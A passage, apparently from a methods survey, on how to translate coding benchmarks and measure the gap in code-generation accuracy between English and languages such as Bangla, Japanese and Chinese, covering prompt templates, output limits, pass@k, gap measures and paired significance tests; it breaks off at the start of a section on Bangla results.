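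On tasks from programming contests, Tokumasu and colleagues found that the highest median accuracy usually came from the languages that a dataset officially supports. This may be because official problem statements are better written than translations, but models may also have seen the official statements during training.

### A procedure for translating coding tasks

These cases suggest the following procedure for a new parallel benchmark.

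1. Repair the English tasks first. Remove ambiguities before anyone starts to translate, and use the repaired version for the English score as well. Otherwise the translators may fix problems in one language only.

2. Translate the description and leave the code alone. Function names, parameter names, sample inputs and outputs, and tests should be identical in every language. For technical terms, native-speaking programmers should decide which ones people in their field normally leave in English, and apply the list to all tasks. Boussaha, AlQadi and colleagues (2025), in *3LM*, an Arabic benchmark built in this way, caution that its mix of languages may not capture the difficulties of a fully Arabic programming context.

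3. Have two native speakers who can program translate each task independently, and a third person merge the drafts. If there is only enough money to correct machine translations, automatic scores can help to decide which ones to read first. Boussaha and colleagues compared back-translations with the originals using ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. Native Arabic speakers with Python experience reviewed every HumanEval prompt that scored below 0.85 and every MBPP prompt below 0.8. This kept all 164 HumanEval tasks, whereas HumanEval-XL lost half of them. But one wrong word barely lowers ROUGE-L, so someone should also read a sample of the prompts with high scores.

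4. Test whether the translation still determines the task. Give it to a native-speaking programmer who has not seen the English version, hide the sample outputs, and run their program against the tests. For example, one HumanEval task asks how often a substring occurs in a string and specifies that overlapping cases count. The string "aaaa" contains "aa" three times if overlaps count and twice if they do not. If the translator omits that condition, a programmer who relies on the text may well get two, while a model may get three from the sample output in the docstring. Another programmer should do the same with the English text, because a failure in both languages points to a bad task and not to a bad translation.

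5. Look for remaining errors with several strong models. A translator should reread every task that most of them solve in English but fail in the other language, and change the text only if it is actually wrong. Rewording a correct prompt until the models pass would erase the gap that the benchmark is meant to measure. A random sample of solved tasks needs the same check, because models can work around errors like the one with "Thursday".

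6. Estimate how much of the gap comes from wording. Tokumasu and colleagues describe an earlier study, *NLPerturbator*, in which typos, paraphrases and small changes of grammar in English prompts consistently lowered the scores of code models. An accurate but awkward translation could have a similar effect. To check this, a person who has not seen the originals can translate the finished prompts back into English, and the researchers can run the models on both English versions. If the back-translated prompts score 5 points lower, then a gap of 6 points in the other language may have little to do with how well the model understands that language.

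## Running the models under equal conditions in every language

A fair comparison requires accurate translations and the same conditions for running the models in every language. If a reply is cut off or a script fails to extract the code from it, the program fails its tests, and the score looks the same as if the model had misunderstood the task. English left in the prompt can instead hide a gap by revealing what the task is.

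### English and code left in the prompt

One HumanEval task asks for all the prefixes of a string, from shortest to longest. For mHumanEval, Raihan and colleagues translated only the description, so the rest of the prompt is the same in all 204 languages:

```python
def all_prefixes(string: str) -> List[str]:
    """ (description in the prompt language)
    >>> all_prefixes('abc')
    ['a', 'ab', 'abc']
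    """
```

The name and the example are enough to write this function, and the example also shows the order. Visible tests, like those Jalil and colleagues added to Bangla prompts, help in a similar way.

Clues like these help most in the language that the model understands least, so they shrink the gap. Suppose that a model understands a share u of the descriptions and solves all of those tasks, and that it can solve a share c of the others from the clues alone. Its score is then

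u + (1 − u) · c

and the gap between English and Bangla is

(u_English − u_Bangla) · (1 − c)

If the model correctly interprets 90 percent of the descriptions in English and 60 percent in Bangla, the gap without clues is 30 percentage points. If the clues are enough to solve half of the tasks whose descriptions it misinterprets, the gap falls to 15 points. Researchers can roughly estimate that share by deleting the descriptions and counting how many tasks the model still solves, though it may have memorized some of them from its training data.

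Afrin and colleagues kept English signatures in CoderEval because the tests and other code in the source projects depend on them. They left the other project code out of the prompts because it is mostly in English and could have influenced the comparison. English names are easier to avoid in a benchmark of self-contained functions. The prompt can ask for a function called `f`, and the test script can add the line `all_prefixes = f` before running the tests.

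The team also ran a check on 100 random Python tasks in Italian. In one version they translated the function signatures into Italian, and in the other they kept the signatures in English but told the model to write comments and identifiers (the names of functions and variables) in Italian. They chose Italian because a signature in Chinese would have mixed two scripts. The signature's language partly determined the language of the names and comments, but the models did not use Italian consistently. The check did not measure whether the programs were correct, so it does not show how much an English signature helps a model solve the task.

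A benchmark can also leave the task description in English. Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Tucano 2 Cool*, adapted HumanEval to test their small Portuguese models. They translated the instruction that asks for a solution, then inserted HumanEval's own prompt below it. They say this isolates the effect of prompt language, but they don't mention translating the docstrings, which describe the tasks. If those are still in English, the scores show little about how well a model reads a specification in Portuguese.

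### Prompt templates

Researchers usually place each task inside a template, a fixed text with instructions for the model. In mHumanEval, the template is in English and differs between models.

| Model | English text around the task |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 | Asks for a Python function in a code block |
| Claude 3.5 | Asks for a Python snippet in a code block |
| Llama 3 | Describes the model as an assistant that writes Python |
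| Codestral | Names Python as the language of the solution |
| WizardCoder | Asks for a suitable response, without mentioning Python |
| Aya | None |

The paper also includes a prompt template for DeepSeek-Coder, but the template contains a request for a quick-sort algorithm instead of the benchmark task. DeepSeek-Coder solved 90 percent of the English tasks, so the runs must have used a different prompt.

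Each model has the same template in every language, so differences between templates do not distort the gap for a single model, but they make it harder to compare gaps between models. With a Zulu task, GPT-4o had an English sentence telling it to write Python, while Aya had to infer the programming language from the code in the prompt. Given a Sinhala prompt to reverse a list, WizardCoder wrote a program in C. Its template did not mention Python, but that was not the only problem, because the program also divides by zero and multiplies a number by a string.

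Studies also differ in whether they translate the template. Afrin and colleagues used an English system prompt, the part of the input that sets the model's general behaviour, and translated only the description. Tokumasu and colleagues prepared a template in each language. Both choices are realistic, since a Bangla speaker may write to a chatbot entirely in Bangla or use a coding tool with English instructions built in. But a "Chinese prompt" contains more Chinese in Tokumasu's study than in Afrin's, so the gaps they report are not directly comparable.

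### Temperature, repeated attempts and model versions

Raihan and colleagues ran the OpenAI and Anthropic models at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the output fairly random. If a model solves a task half the time in each of two languages, one attempt per language will give different results half the time, even though the language has no effect. Over many tasks these differences tend to cancel out, but on a benchmark of 164 tasks they can still move the score by a few points.

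Afrin and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes the model nearly always pick the most likely token. The output can still vary, so they ran every prompt ten times and collected 69,000 programs. But the ten answers to one prompt are probably very similar, and therefore contain much less information than ten independent attempts would. Tokumasu and colleagues ran each set of problems five times and reported the median score.

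The model's version has to stay the same too. Providers update their models, sometimes without changing the name. Tokumasu and colleagues gave exact versions for most of their models, but they could not choose or identify the version used by GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The mHumanEval paper refers to its Anthropic model as Claude 3.5, Claude-3.5-Opus and Claude3-Opus in different places, which leaves the version unclear. A researcher who takes the English score from an older publication may be comparing two versions of a model. It is safer to run all the language versions of a task one after another, in random order, so that any change in the service affects every language equally.

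### Output limits

Researchers also set a maximum reply length, which was 1,000 tokens for the OpenAI and Anthropic models in mHumanEval. This limit probably cut off few answers, because HumanEval functions are short. But replies often include an explanation, and many tokenizers need more tokens for Bangla than for English. Suppose a model explains its plan before writing a 200-token function, and the explanation takes 300 tokens in English and 900 in Bangla. The English reply fits at 500 tokens, but the Bangla reply would need 1,100, so the end of the function is missing and the program fails.

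The same token limit can therefore be stricter in one language than in another. The limit should be high enough that almost no reply reaches it in any language. Models that reason before they answer need a much higher limit, because the reasoning often counts towards it.

### Finding the code in the reply

A script has to separate the program from any explanation around it. Raihan and colleagues used regular expressions, which are search patterns for text, and reported that the code blocks needed little cleaning. Separating them is harder when a model leaves out the usual markers around the code or puts a sentence of explanation inside the block, because Python will try to run that sentence as code.

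Researchers also need a rule for replies that contain several programs. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 sometimes gave Tokumasu and colleagues two solutions to one problem, and the team ran the one that the model described as faster. This makes sense for programming contests, which have time limits, but a faster program is often more complicated and may be wrong where the simple one is right. If a model offers two solutions more often in Japanese than in English, the rule could change the measured gap even if the model understands both languages equally well.

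### GPT-4o's scores on BigCodeBench

A fault of this kind probably caused one result in the study by Tokumasu and colleagues. BigCodeBench contains 1,140 practical Python tasks, such as replacing values in a table and calculating the correlations between its columns. The team drew 288 of the tasks at random, translated them from English into Japanese and Chinese with DeepL, and had native speakers correct the translations. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with the median number of lines per program in brackets.

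| Model | English | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.8 (15.6) | 57.3 (38.3) | 20.1 (12.0) |
| o3-mini | 62.2 (23.0) | 56.6 (19.1) | 50.7 (14.6) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.4 (45.0) | 56.9 (46.0) | 55.6 (46.8) |

In a study by Tokumasu and colleagues, GPT-4o solved twice as many tasks in Japanese as in English. The other five models all did best in English, scoring 3 to 7 points higher than in Japanese. Tokumasu and colleagues list GPT-4o's large difference but do not explain it. They also describe program length as similar across languages, but the length of GPT-4o's programs clearly varied by language on this benchmark.

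The English and Chinese scores are the unusual ones. In Japanese, GPT-4o did about as well as o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. In English, it scored 13 points below the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a much weaker model that GPT-4o easily beat on the study's contest problems.

The team also gave the models English prompts that software had translated from the Japanese or Chinese versions. These scores make a Japanese advantage even less likely:

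| English prompts | GPT-4o | o3-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8 | 62.2 | 63.4 |
| Google Translate, from Japanese | 28.8 | 58.2 | 60.6 |
| Google Translate, from Chinese | 31.9 | 57.0 | 58.0 |
| DeepL, from Japanese | 30.9 | 59.4 | 59.4 |
| DeepL, from Chinese | 28.5 | 54.9 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o, from Japanese | 59.0 | 53.8 | 53.1 |
| GPT-4o, from Chinese | 56.2 | 52.8 | 53.5 |

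GPT-4o could evidently solve 56 to 59 percent of these tasks from English prompts. Its translations were probably not clearer than the others, because o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse with them. GPT-4o might do better with its own wording, but this would not explain its high score on the Japanese prompts, which came from DeepL and human editors.

The most likely explanation is that many programs in the low-scoring runs were incomplete. This is an inference from the scores and program lengths, not a finding of the study. An output limit may have cut the replies short, or the script may have extracted only part of the code. For example, programs for BigCodeBench tasks often need to import libraries such as pandas. A script that starts copying at the line with `def` would miss any imports above it, and the program would then stop with an error.

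Short programs are not always incomplete. In Chinese, the median length of o3-mini's programs was only 14.6 lines, and about half of them passed. GPT-4o may also have repeated the task description inside its Japanese programs, which would make them longer without making them more correct. Until someone checks the raw replies, these scores are not good evidence that Japanese prompts help GPT-4o or that Chinese ones hurt it.

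GPT-4o has other strange scores in the study, and those runs need checking too. On the easiest AtCoder problems, it solved 23.3 percent in Bulgarian and 34.9 percent in Norwegian, while the small Llama model solved 40.2 and 42.3 percent.

### What to record for each run

A researcher who keeps the following records can find such faults before publishing a gap.

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, model version, settings and date | Check that conditions were the same in every language |
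| Raw reply | Repeat the extraction without running the model again |
| Truncation | See whether the reply ended by itself or reached the limit |
| Extraction | See how many code blocks the script found and which one it used |
| Compilation or syntax check | See whether the code is valid in the programming language |
| Tests passed and error messages | See where a valid program went wrong |

Afrin and colleagues reported compilation rates only for Java, because Python has no separate compilation step. But Python can check a program's syntax without running it, which separates two kinds of error in mHumanEval. Given a prompt in Rundi, a language of Burundi, Aya replaced the Python keywords `for` and `return` with `kuri` and `subiza`, so its program fails the syntax check. GPT-3.5's `sindikiza` passes the check, because it looks like an ordinary function call, and causes an error only when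 the program runs. Both errors are real effects of the prompt language, whereas a reply that reaches the output limit may contain a correct program that needed more space.

These records help to locate a gap, as the Java results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show. With English prompts, 49.0 percent of the programs compiled and 37.1 percent passed the tests. With Hindi prompts, 33.9 percent compiled and 17.9 percent passed. Assuming that every program that passed had also compiled, about 76 percent of the compiled programs passed in English and 53 percent in Hindi. So part of the gap comes from programs that didn't compile, and part from programs that compiled but failed the tests. Claude's prompts included an extra instruction, in English, to put each method inside a class so that it would compile. The raw replies could show whether Claude followed this instruction less often when the task was in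 Hindi.

Researchers also have to decide how to count a reply whose code the script cannot find. An automatic coding tool would fail on it, but a person could copy the code by hand, so it is useful to report one score that counts these replies as failures and another after fixing the script. Any fix has to apply to every language. If a researcher raises the output limit and reruns only the Bangla replies that were cut off, Bangla gets extra attempts that English did not have.

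## Scoring the programs and computing the gap

Each program either passes or fails its tests. To compute the gap, a researcher combines these results into a score for each task, compares the scores for two languages, and estimates how much of the difference could be due to chance. Each step involves a choice that can change the size of the gap, or even which language scores higher.

### Pass@k

Suppose a model writes n programs for a task and c of them pass all the tests. Pass@k is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n include at least one that passes. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k programs, and C(n − c, k) of these picks contain only failures, so

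pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If fewer than k programs failed, every pick of k programs includes a correct one and pass@k is 1. For k = 1, the formula reduces to c / n, the share of programs that passed. A benchmark's score is the average pass@k over its tasks.

For example, if 5 of 20 programs pass, pass@1 is 0.25. Of the 184,756 ways to pick ten of the 20 programs, 3,003 include no passing program, so pass@10 is 1 − 3,003/184,756, or about 0.98.

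Chen and colleagues proved that the first formula is correct on average for any number of samples, while the shortcut 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which comes to 0.94 here, gives values that are too low. The error is larger when n is small. If a study generated 200 programs per task in English but only 20 in Bangla, the shortcut would create a gap even if the model did equally well in both languages.

Languages with the same pass@1 can differ greatly at higher k. In this invented example, the model writes 20 programs per task in each language:

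| Language | Result | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 of 20 programs pass on every task | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Language A | 5 of 20 programs pass on every task | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Language B | All 20 pass on a quarter of the tasks, none on the rest | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Languages A and B are both 25 points behind English at k = 1. At k = 10, language A is 2 points behind and language B is 75 points behind. Retrying helps in language A because the model can solve every task, but less reliably than in English. Retrying does not help in language B, possibly because the model misreads the same descriptions every time. A gap reported without its value of k is therefore incomplete, and it helps to report the gap for at least two values of k.

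For high values of k, pass@k is also realistic only if someone can recognise the correct program. Codex-S, a version of Codex that Chen and colleagues trained further on standalone functions, solved 37.7 percent of HumanEval with one program per task. With 100 programs per task, at least one was correct for 77.5 percent of the tasks, but finding it required the benchmark's own tests. When the team instead chose the program to which the model assigned the highest average probability per token, the score was 44.5 percent. Pass@1 is therefore much closer than pass@100 to what a user without tests will experience.

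The best temperature also depends on k. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied programs are more likely to include a correct one. Temperature can also affect languages differently. In *From Effectiveness to Efficiency*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave ten models 52 Python tasks in English and Chinese and counted a task as solved if any of 20 programs passed. At a temperature of 0.2, the models solved an average of 56 percent of the tasks in English and 58 percent in Chinese. At 0.8, they solved 61 percent in English and 59 percent in Chinese. The language with the higher score changed, but 2 points is only about one task out of 52.

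Pass@k cannot fall as k rises if all the values come from the same programs, because going from k to k + 1 multiplies a task's chance of failure by (n − c − k) / (n − k), which is at most 1. Readers can use this to check published tables. If a row shows a lower pass@100 than pass@10, as some rows for translated prompts in *TigerCoder* do, the values come from separate sets of programs or there is a mistake. Researchers can legitimately use separate sets if they chose a different temperature for each k, but they should say so.

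### Four ways to state the same gap

In *TigerCoder*, Raihan and colleagues report a pass@1 of 0.79 for GPT-3.5 on the English version of mHumanEval and 0.56 on the Bangla version. The table shows four ways to calculate this gap, where E is the English score and B is the Bangla score. The last two columns apply the same formulas to two invented models.

| Measure | Formula | GPT-3.5, 0.79 and 0.56 | Model X, 0.98 and 0.90 | Model Y, 0.50 and 0.40 |
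|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | E − B | 23 | 8 | 10 |
| Share retained | B / E | 71% | 92% | 80% |
| Failure ratio | (1 − B) / (1 − E) | 2.1 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Odds ratio | [E / (1 − E)] / [B / (1 − B)] | 3.0 | 5.4 | 1.5 |

Model X has the smaller gap when measured in points or by the share of its score retained, but the larger gap when measured by the relative increase in failures or by odds. All of these measurements are correct. When prompts switch to Bangla, model X loses fewer tasks than model Y, but its users see five times as many failures, while model Y's users see only a fifth more.

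Points are the easiest to interpret, because 23 points means 23 more failed tasks out of every 100. The share retained, which Anthropic uses in its documentation, is unstable for weak models. A model that solves four of 164 tasks in English and two in Bangla retains only 50 percent, but the difference is just two tasks. The failure ratio is unstable for strong models because they fail so few tasks. The odds ratio gives the same answer whether one counts successes or failures, but few readers find odds intuitive. Publishing both scores is safest, because readers can then compute any of the four measures, which they can't do from a retained share without the English score.

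### Summarising many languages

With more than two languages, some studies report the difference between the best and the worst. Tokumasu and colleagues define the gap this way, using each language's median accuracy over five runs. This measure doesn't assume that English is best, but it can never be negative, and chance alone makes it positive. If language had no effect and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the gap would average 3.4 points with three languages and 7.7 points with the 23 languages in HumanEval-XL.

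Small sets of tasks make this worse. Tokumasu and colleagues report a gap of 18.7 points, one of the larger ones in their study, for DeepSeek-V3.2 on easy problems from LeetCode, a site for practising coding interviews. The study used only 16 of these problems, so the gap amounts to three problems. To check whether a best-minus-worst gap is larger than chance would produce, a researcher can shuffle the language labels within each task many times and compute the gap after each shuffle. If the language matters, the real gap should be larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

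When a benchmark covers 204 languages, as mHumanEval does, it makes sense to average the scores within each of the six resource classes. But a class average can hide large differences between languages. Three languages with scores of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.40 have the same average as three with 0.60 each. The average also gives Bangla the same weight as Hebrew, which is in the same class but has far fewer speakers. Machine translations tend to be worse in the lower-resource classes, so a drop from one class to the next may reflect the translations as well as the models.

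In *Language Ranker*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compare how a model represents a sentence internally in two languages, without using test scores. They give the model an English sentence and its translation, and record the vector it computes for the last token of each at layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. They take the cosine similarity of the two vectors at each layer and average the five values. They used 2,000 sentence pairs for each language. For Llama 2, the similarity to English was 0.74 for French, 0.72 for German, 0.55 for Chinese, 0.28 for Urdu and 0.24 for Kannada, a language of southern India.

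This method needs few resources and no test questions, so it could help identify languages that deserve a closer look, but it does not measure how well a model performs. On ARC, a multiple-choice science test, Llama 2 answered 27 percent of the questions correctly in German and 24 percent in Kannada. Both scores are close to what guessing would give with four options, even though the two languages differ greatly in their similarity to English. Gemma 7B showed the expected pattern, with 68 percent in German and 48 percent in Kannada, but Li and colleagues used only 100 questions per language and did not test code. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which is unavailable for closed models. Finally, because it uses English as the standard, no language can score higher than English, so the method could not detect a case in which Chinese prompts produce better programs.

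### Testing a gap between two languages

A score from 164 tasks would change if the benchmark contained 164 other tasks of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger set. With one program per task, the standard error of a score p from N tasks, which is the typical size of its random error, is

√(p · (1 − p) / N)

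A score of 0.79 on 164 tasks has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 6 points in each direction.

One could compute such an interval for each language and see whether the two overlap, but this wastes information. In a parallel benchmark, both languages face the same tasks, and a task that is hard in English is usually hard in Bangla too. Miller recommends comparing two models task by task for this reason, and the same method works for two languages. Each task then falls into one of four groups. In this invented example, the totals match GPT-3.5's two scores:

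| | Solved in Bangla | Not solved in Bangla |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in English | 85 | 45 |
| Not solved in English | 7 | 27 |

The model solves 130 tasks in English and 92 in Bangla. The 85 tasks solved in both languages and the 27 solved in neither say nothing about which language is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 52. If the language had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. With b tasks solved only in English and c only in Bangla, the test statistic is

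(b − c)² / (b + c)

The test statistic here is 38² / 52 = 27.8. Values above 3.84 occur less than 5 percent of the time by chance, so the gap is statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 15 to 31 points.

Now suppose the model solves 18 tasks only in English and 10 only in Bangla. The gap is 8 tasks, or 4.9 points, and the statistic is 8² / 28 = 2.3, which is not significant. The confidence interval runs from about −1 to 11 points. This doesn't show that the model performs equally well in both languages, because the result is compatible with a gap of 10 points as well as with no gap.

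Cohen's g measures how lopsided the disagreements are:

g = b / (b + c) − 0.5

The effect size g is 0.37 in the first example and 0.14 in the second. Afrin and colleagues call values of 0.25 or more large and those between 0.05 and 0.15 small. But g ignores the tasks that the model solves in both languages or in neither. If a model solved four tasks only in English and none only in Bangla, g would be 0.5, its highest possible value, even if the benchmark had a thousand tasks. Reports should therefore give g alongside the gap in points.

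Even when the gap is zero, a model may solve different tasks in each language. Jiang and colleagues report the share of tasks that a model solves in only one language, which they call the correctness difference rate. At a temperature of 0.2, CodeGen2.5 solved 52 percent of the tasks in English and 52 percent in Chinese, but it solved 12 percent of the tasks in only one of the two. There were 52 tasks, so it solved three only in English and three only in Chinese.

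Random sampling alone produces some disagreements, and Jiang and colleagues did not measure how many, so language may not have caused these six. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which concerns changes in a model's behaviour, describes a control that compares two samples from the same model under the same conditions. Here, that would mean running the English prompts twice and treating the second run as another language. Only disagreements beyond the number found between the two English runs would count as evidence of a language effect.

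The correctness difference rate can also be used to check published tables, because it must equal the English score plus the Chinese score minus twice the share of tasks solved in both languages. At a temperature of 0.8, CodeGen2.5 has scores of 0.46 and 0.48 and solved 0.40 of the tasks in both languages, which gives a rate of 0.14, but Jiang and colleagues list 0.25. They also list GPT-3.5 as solving 67 percent of the tasks in both languages but 66 percent in Chinese, which is impossible. Some of the figures for that temperature must be wrong, which is another reason for caution about the apparent switch from Chinese to English.

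### Why ten runs do not make ten times as many tasks

Researchers often run each prompt several times to reduce sampling noise, but the additional programs do not count as additional tasks. If ten runs gave identical results in the example with 18 tasks solved only in English and 10 only in Bangla, counting every run separately would give 180 against 100 and raise the statistic from 2.3 to 22.9. The gap would then look highly significant, although the nine extra runs added no information.

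Afrin and colleagues appear to have pooled their ten runs on CoderEval in this way. They applied McNemar's test to the outcome of each task in each run, and their percentages fit a total of 2,300 programs per language and not 230 tasks. For example, GPT-4o mini's English score of 23.35 percent in Python corresponds to 537 of 2,300 programs. (They label these scores pass@10, but a share of all programs is pass@1.)

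Afrin and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so their ten runs were probably very similar. Their published figures are enough to estimate how much this matters, because McNemar's statistic equals 2 · g · (b − c). If the ten runs had been identical, the correct statistic would be a tenth of the pooled one. The table shows both statistics for six of the 11 CoderEval comparisons they marked as significant. The values are approximate because they are calculated from rounded figures.

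| Comparison with English | Difference in points | Statistic, runs pooled | Statistic, if runs were identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Java, Hindi | −19.2 | 389 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4o mini, Python, Chinese | +6.7 | 86 | 8.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Python, Chinese | +5.9 | 68 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Python, Spanish | −2.7 | 47 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Python, Chinese | +3.1 | 27 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Java, Spanish | −2.1 | 9 | 0.9 |

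The true values lie between the last two columns. In the worst case, five of the 11 results would still exceed 3.84. The large drop for Claude with Hindi prompts holds in both columns. The small differences of 2 or 3 points are much less certain than the published tests suggest.

The same problem appears in the team's second benchmark, ClassEval, which contains 100 Python classes. Afrin and colleagues tested Claude on it ten times but each of the other two models only once. They marked Claude's 4.5-point drop from English to Italian as significant, but not DeepSeek's 5-point drop from English to Spanish. One reason is that the test for Claude used 1,000 pairs of results, while the test for DeepSeek used only 100. When the two results in a pair differed, Claude's also favored English more consistently than DeepSeek's.

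Miller advises averaging the runs of each task and computing the standard error from these averages, which makes the task the unit of analysis. For a language gap, this means subtracting each task's pass rate in Bangla from its pass rate in English and computing the standard error from the spread of these differences.

Resampling by task, also known as a cluster bootstrap, does the same thing and works for any measure of the gap:

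1. Draw tasks at random from the benchmark, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Some tasks will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each task drawn, keep all of its runs in all languages together.
3. Compute the gap on this new set, in whatever form the study reports it.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the confidence interval.

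Miller considers resampling unnecessary for simple averages, where a formula is enough. Resampling is more useful for odds ratios, pass@10 or averages over several languages, which need more complicated formulas. *A Calibrated Instrument* resamples whole questions because different wordings of one question are not independent.

Translations of one task are not independent either. MGSM's 2,500 questions in ten non-English languages are 250 problems, each translated ten times. Miller computed the standard error of an average MGSM score with Anthropic models and got 0.86 points when treating all 2,500 questions as independent, but 1.62 when grouping the translations of each problem. Such underestimates seem to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, a 2026 study by Messing found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small.

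### How many tasks and runs a study needs

Running the model more times on each question reduces the variance of the score only up to a point. Miller works through an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly across the questions, from 0 to 100%. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the variance by a third, and four reduce it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

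Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor way to remove this noise. It mostly turns a task the model solves 60 percent of the time into one it always solves, and a task it solves 40 percent of the time into one it always fails. This makes the answers more repeatable but increases the differences between tasks. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variance.

The number of tasks matters more. If a share d of the tasks is solved in only one of the two languages, the number needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of size δ is roughly

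N = 7.85 · d / δ²

In the example with 28 disagreements among 164 tasks, d is 0.17. Detecting a gap of 5 points would then take about 530 tasks. The table shows the smallest gap that benchmarks of different sizes could reliably detect at this level of disagreement.

| Tasks | Example | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | HumanEval-XL | 13 points |
| 164 | HumanEval, mHumanEval | 9 points |
| 288 | The BigCodeBench sample of Tokumasu and colleagues | 7 points |
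| 974 | MBPP-Bangla | 4 points |

Tokumasu and colleagues chose 288 tasks so that a single score would have a margin of error of 5 points. Detecting a difference between two scores requires a separate calculation, and several of the gaps they found on this benchmark were smaller than 7 points. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, can calculate how many tasks are needed, taking into account that the same tasks tend to be hard under both conditions.

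Testing many languages also makes false positives more likely. If a researcher compares 22 languages with English and none of them has any effect, about one comparison will still appear significant at the 5 percent level. Holm's correction guards against even one false positive by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the results reported as significant. Afrin and colleagues used Benjamini-Hochberg, but it cannot repair test results already inflated by pooling runs. If their ten runs had been identical, applying the correction to all 24 comparisons on CoderEval would leave only two significant: Claude's lower score with Hindi prompts in Java and GPT-4o mini's higher score with Chinese prompts in Python.

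A researcher can fit one statistical model to all the results instead of running many separate tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) estimates an effect for each language model and a random effect for each question's difficulty. With two language models, this gives the same result as Miller's paired method. To compare prompt languages, a researcher would replace the effect of the language model with the effect of the prompt language. Researchers still need to correct for multiple comparisons afterwards.

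### What pass@k leaves out

Pass@k doesn't distinguish among correct programs or among wrong ones. Compilation rates separate wrong programs that compile from those that don't, as they did for Claude's Java programs. Other measures apply to correct programs.

Static-analysis tools look for problems in code without running it. Afrin and colleagues used several, including Pylint and flake8, which check Python code for likely errors and departures from style rules. Flake8 found significantly more problems in code from non-English prompts for every model and language, and Pylint did so in all but one case. Most of the extra warnings were about formatting, such as long lines, and serious errors did not consistently increase. Tokumasu and colleagues divided the number of Pylint warnings by program length and found similar rates for English, Japanese and Chinese prompts.

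These results conflict less than they seem to. Afrin and colleagues again used all ten runs in their tests, so even tiny differences could be statistically significant. On ClassEval, they measured the size of Claude's differences with Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1. The values were between −0.11 and 0.07, which they consider negligible. An automatic formatter can also fix most style problems. For Java, one of their tools could check only programs that compiled, so the comparison left out many of the worst ones. A fairer comparison would use only tasks for which the programs from both prompt languages compiled.

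Correct programs can also differ in speed. Jiang and colleagues ran them on inputs of increasing size and estimated how quickly the running time grew. One HumanEval task asks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. GPT-3.5 sorted the list and compared neighbours when prompted in English, but when prompted in Chinese it compared every pair, which takes far longer on a long list. The estimated growth differed for about 40 percent of the tasks that a model solved in both languages. Without a comparison between two sets of English runs, we can't tell how much of this difference is due to language.

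Users may also care which language the comments are in. In Afrin's study, Claude responded to Hindi prompts with English comments for 30.6 percent of the Python tasks and Hindi comments for 0.9 percent. With Chinese prompts, it wrote Chinese comments more often than English ones, at 17.6 and 11.9 percent. Whether English comments are a fault depends on who will read the program, since a student may need Hindi while an international team may prefer English.

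Measures of text similarity are poor substitutes for tests. Consider three possible last lines for the leap-year function, of which the first is the reference solution:

```python
return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 and year % 400 == 0)
return calendar.isleap(year)
```

The second line differs from the first by one word, but it rejects every year, because a number divisible by 400 is also divisible by 100. The third shares almost no text with the first but is correct if the program imports Python's calendar module. A similarity score would rank the second line far above the third. In a comparison of prompt languages, it would also penalise a correct program for having Bangla comments if the reference has English ones.

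CodeBLEU modifies BLEU by giving more weight to keywords and also comparing the code's structure and data flow, but it still measures resemblance to a reference. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a study of multilingual code generation, uses CodeBLEU only to track training progress, where a smoothly changing score is convenient, and relies on pass@1 for its results.

Code comments cannot be scored by running tests. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) points out that pass@k needs a clear line between right and wrong, whereas many different comments can be valid. Similarity scores do not solve this problem. Tokumasu and colleagues describe a study of generated comments in five languages in which metrics including BLEU and BERTScore gave overlapping scores to comments that experts considered correct and those they considered incorrect.

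That leaves human judgement, which is hard to compare between languages. For *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), experts rated 500 comments per language from each of five models. They judged 298 of CodeGemma's Dutch comments fully correct, but only 55 of its Chinese ones, even though Chinese is far more common in training data. They judged another 221 Chinese comments and 98 Dutch ones partially correct. If different experts rated each language, some of this difference could come from stricter standards for Chinese. Having bilingual experts rate comments in both languages could help separate the raters' standards from the quality of the comments.

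## Measured gaps for Bangla

The most direct comparison available for Bangla is *TigerCoder*, in which Raihan and colleagues ran 13 models on English and Bangla versions of both mHumanEval and MBPP. The table shows nine of the models. Scores are pass@1, the percentage of tasks solved, and gaps are in percentage points.

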